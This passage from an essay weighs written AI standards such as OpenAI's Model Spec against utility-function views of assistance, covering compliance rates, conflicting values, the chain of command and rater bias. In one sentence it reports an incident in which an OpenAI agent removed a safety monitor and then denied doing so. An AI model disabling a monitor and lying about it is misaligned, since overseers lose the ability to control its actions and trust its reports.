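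The Model Spec is much further from the ideal of agreement among everyone affected. OpenAI writes it and sets the firm limits. Most of the other rules are defaults that developers and users can change, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The person who receives the angry email can't change any of them. OpenAI has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes, but it doesn't need their consent.

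Writing a standard down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In OpenAI's own tests, which used an earlier version of the Model Spec, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. With the October update, OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Constantin adds that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

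A defender of utility models can reply that the hardest part is interpreting the standards and weighing them against each other, which someone would still have to do even if compliance were perfect. Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict. Suppose two people who accept all five are deciding what an assistant should do about the angry email. One thinks a single warning is enough, while the other wants the assistant to suggest waiting an hour. They disagree about how much inconvenience is worth accepting to avoid a regret, which is the kind of trade-off a utility function represents.

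OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the October update, offers a partial answer. It explains that the Model Spec's preamble should help resolve ambiguities. It also explains that models should follow a chain of command rather than decide for themselves which instructions are good for society, because otherwise OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The chain of command settles many questions about whose instructions take priority. But people still have to interpret the preamble, and giving so much weight to users' autonomy is itself a moral judgment.

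Training assistants on human judgments about good assistance, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, also brings preferences back in. Like any other ratings, those judgments can depend on how the question is worded, how closely raters pay attention and who is asked. If raters mistake length for thoroughness, they may still favor longer responses when asked which one shows more "care".

This reply shows that standards still require judgment, but that doesn't make them equivalent to a fitted utility function. A rater who hates being interrupted can still recognize that a warning was appropriate, and can give a reason that others can check against the text. Two raters who just like different responses have much less to discuss. How much a written standard narrows raters' disagreements depends heavily on whether it covers difficult cases. This is why Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model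 Spec matters. He argues that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on how to weigh the values in harder cases.
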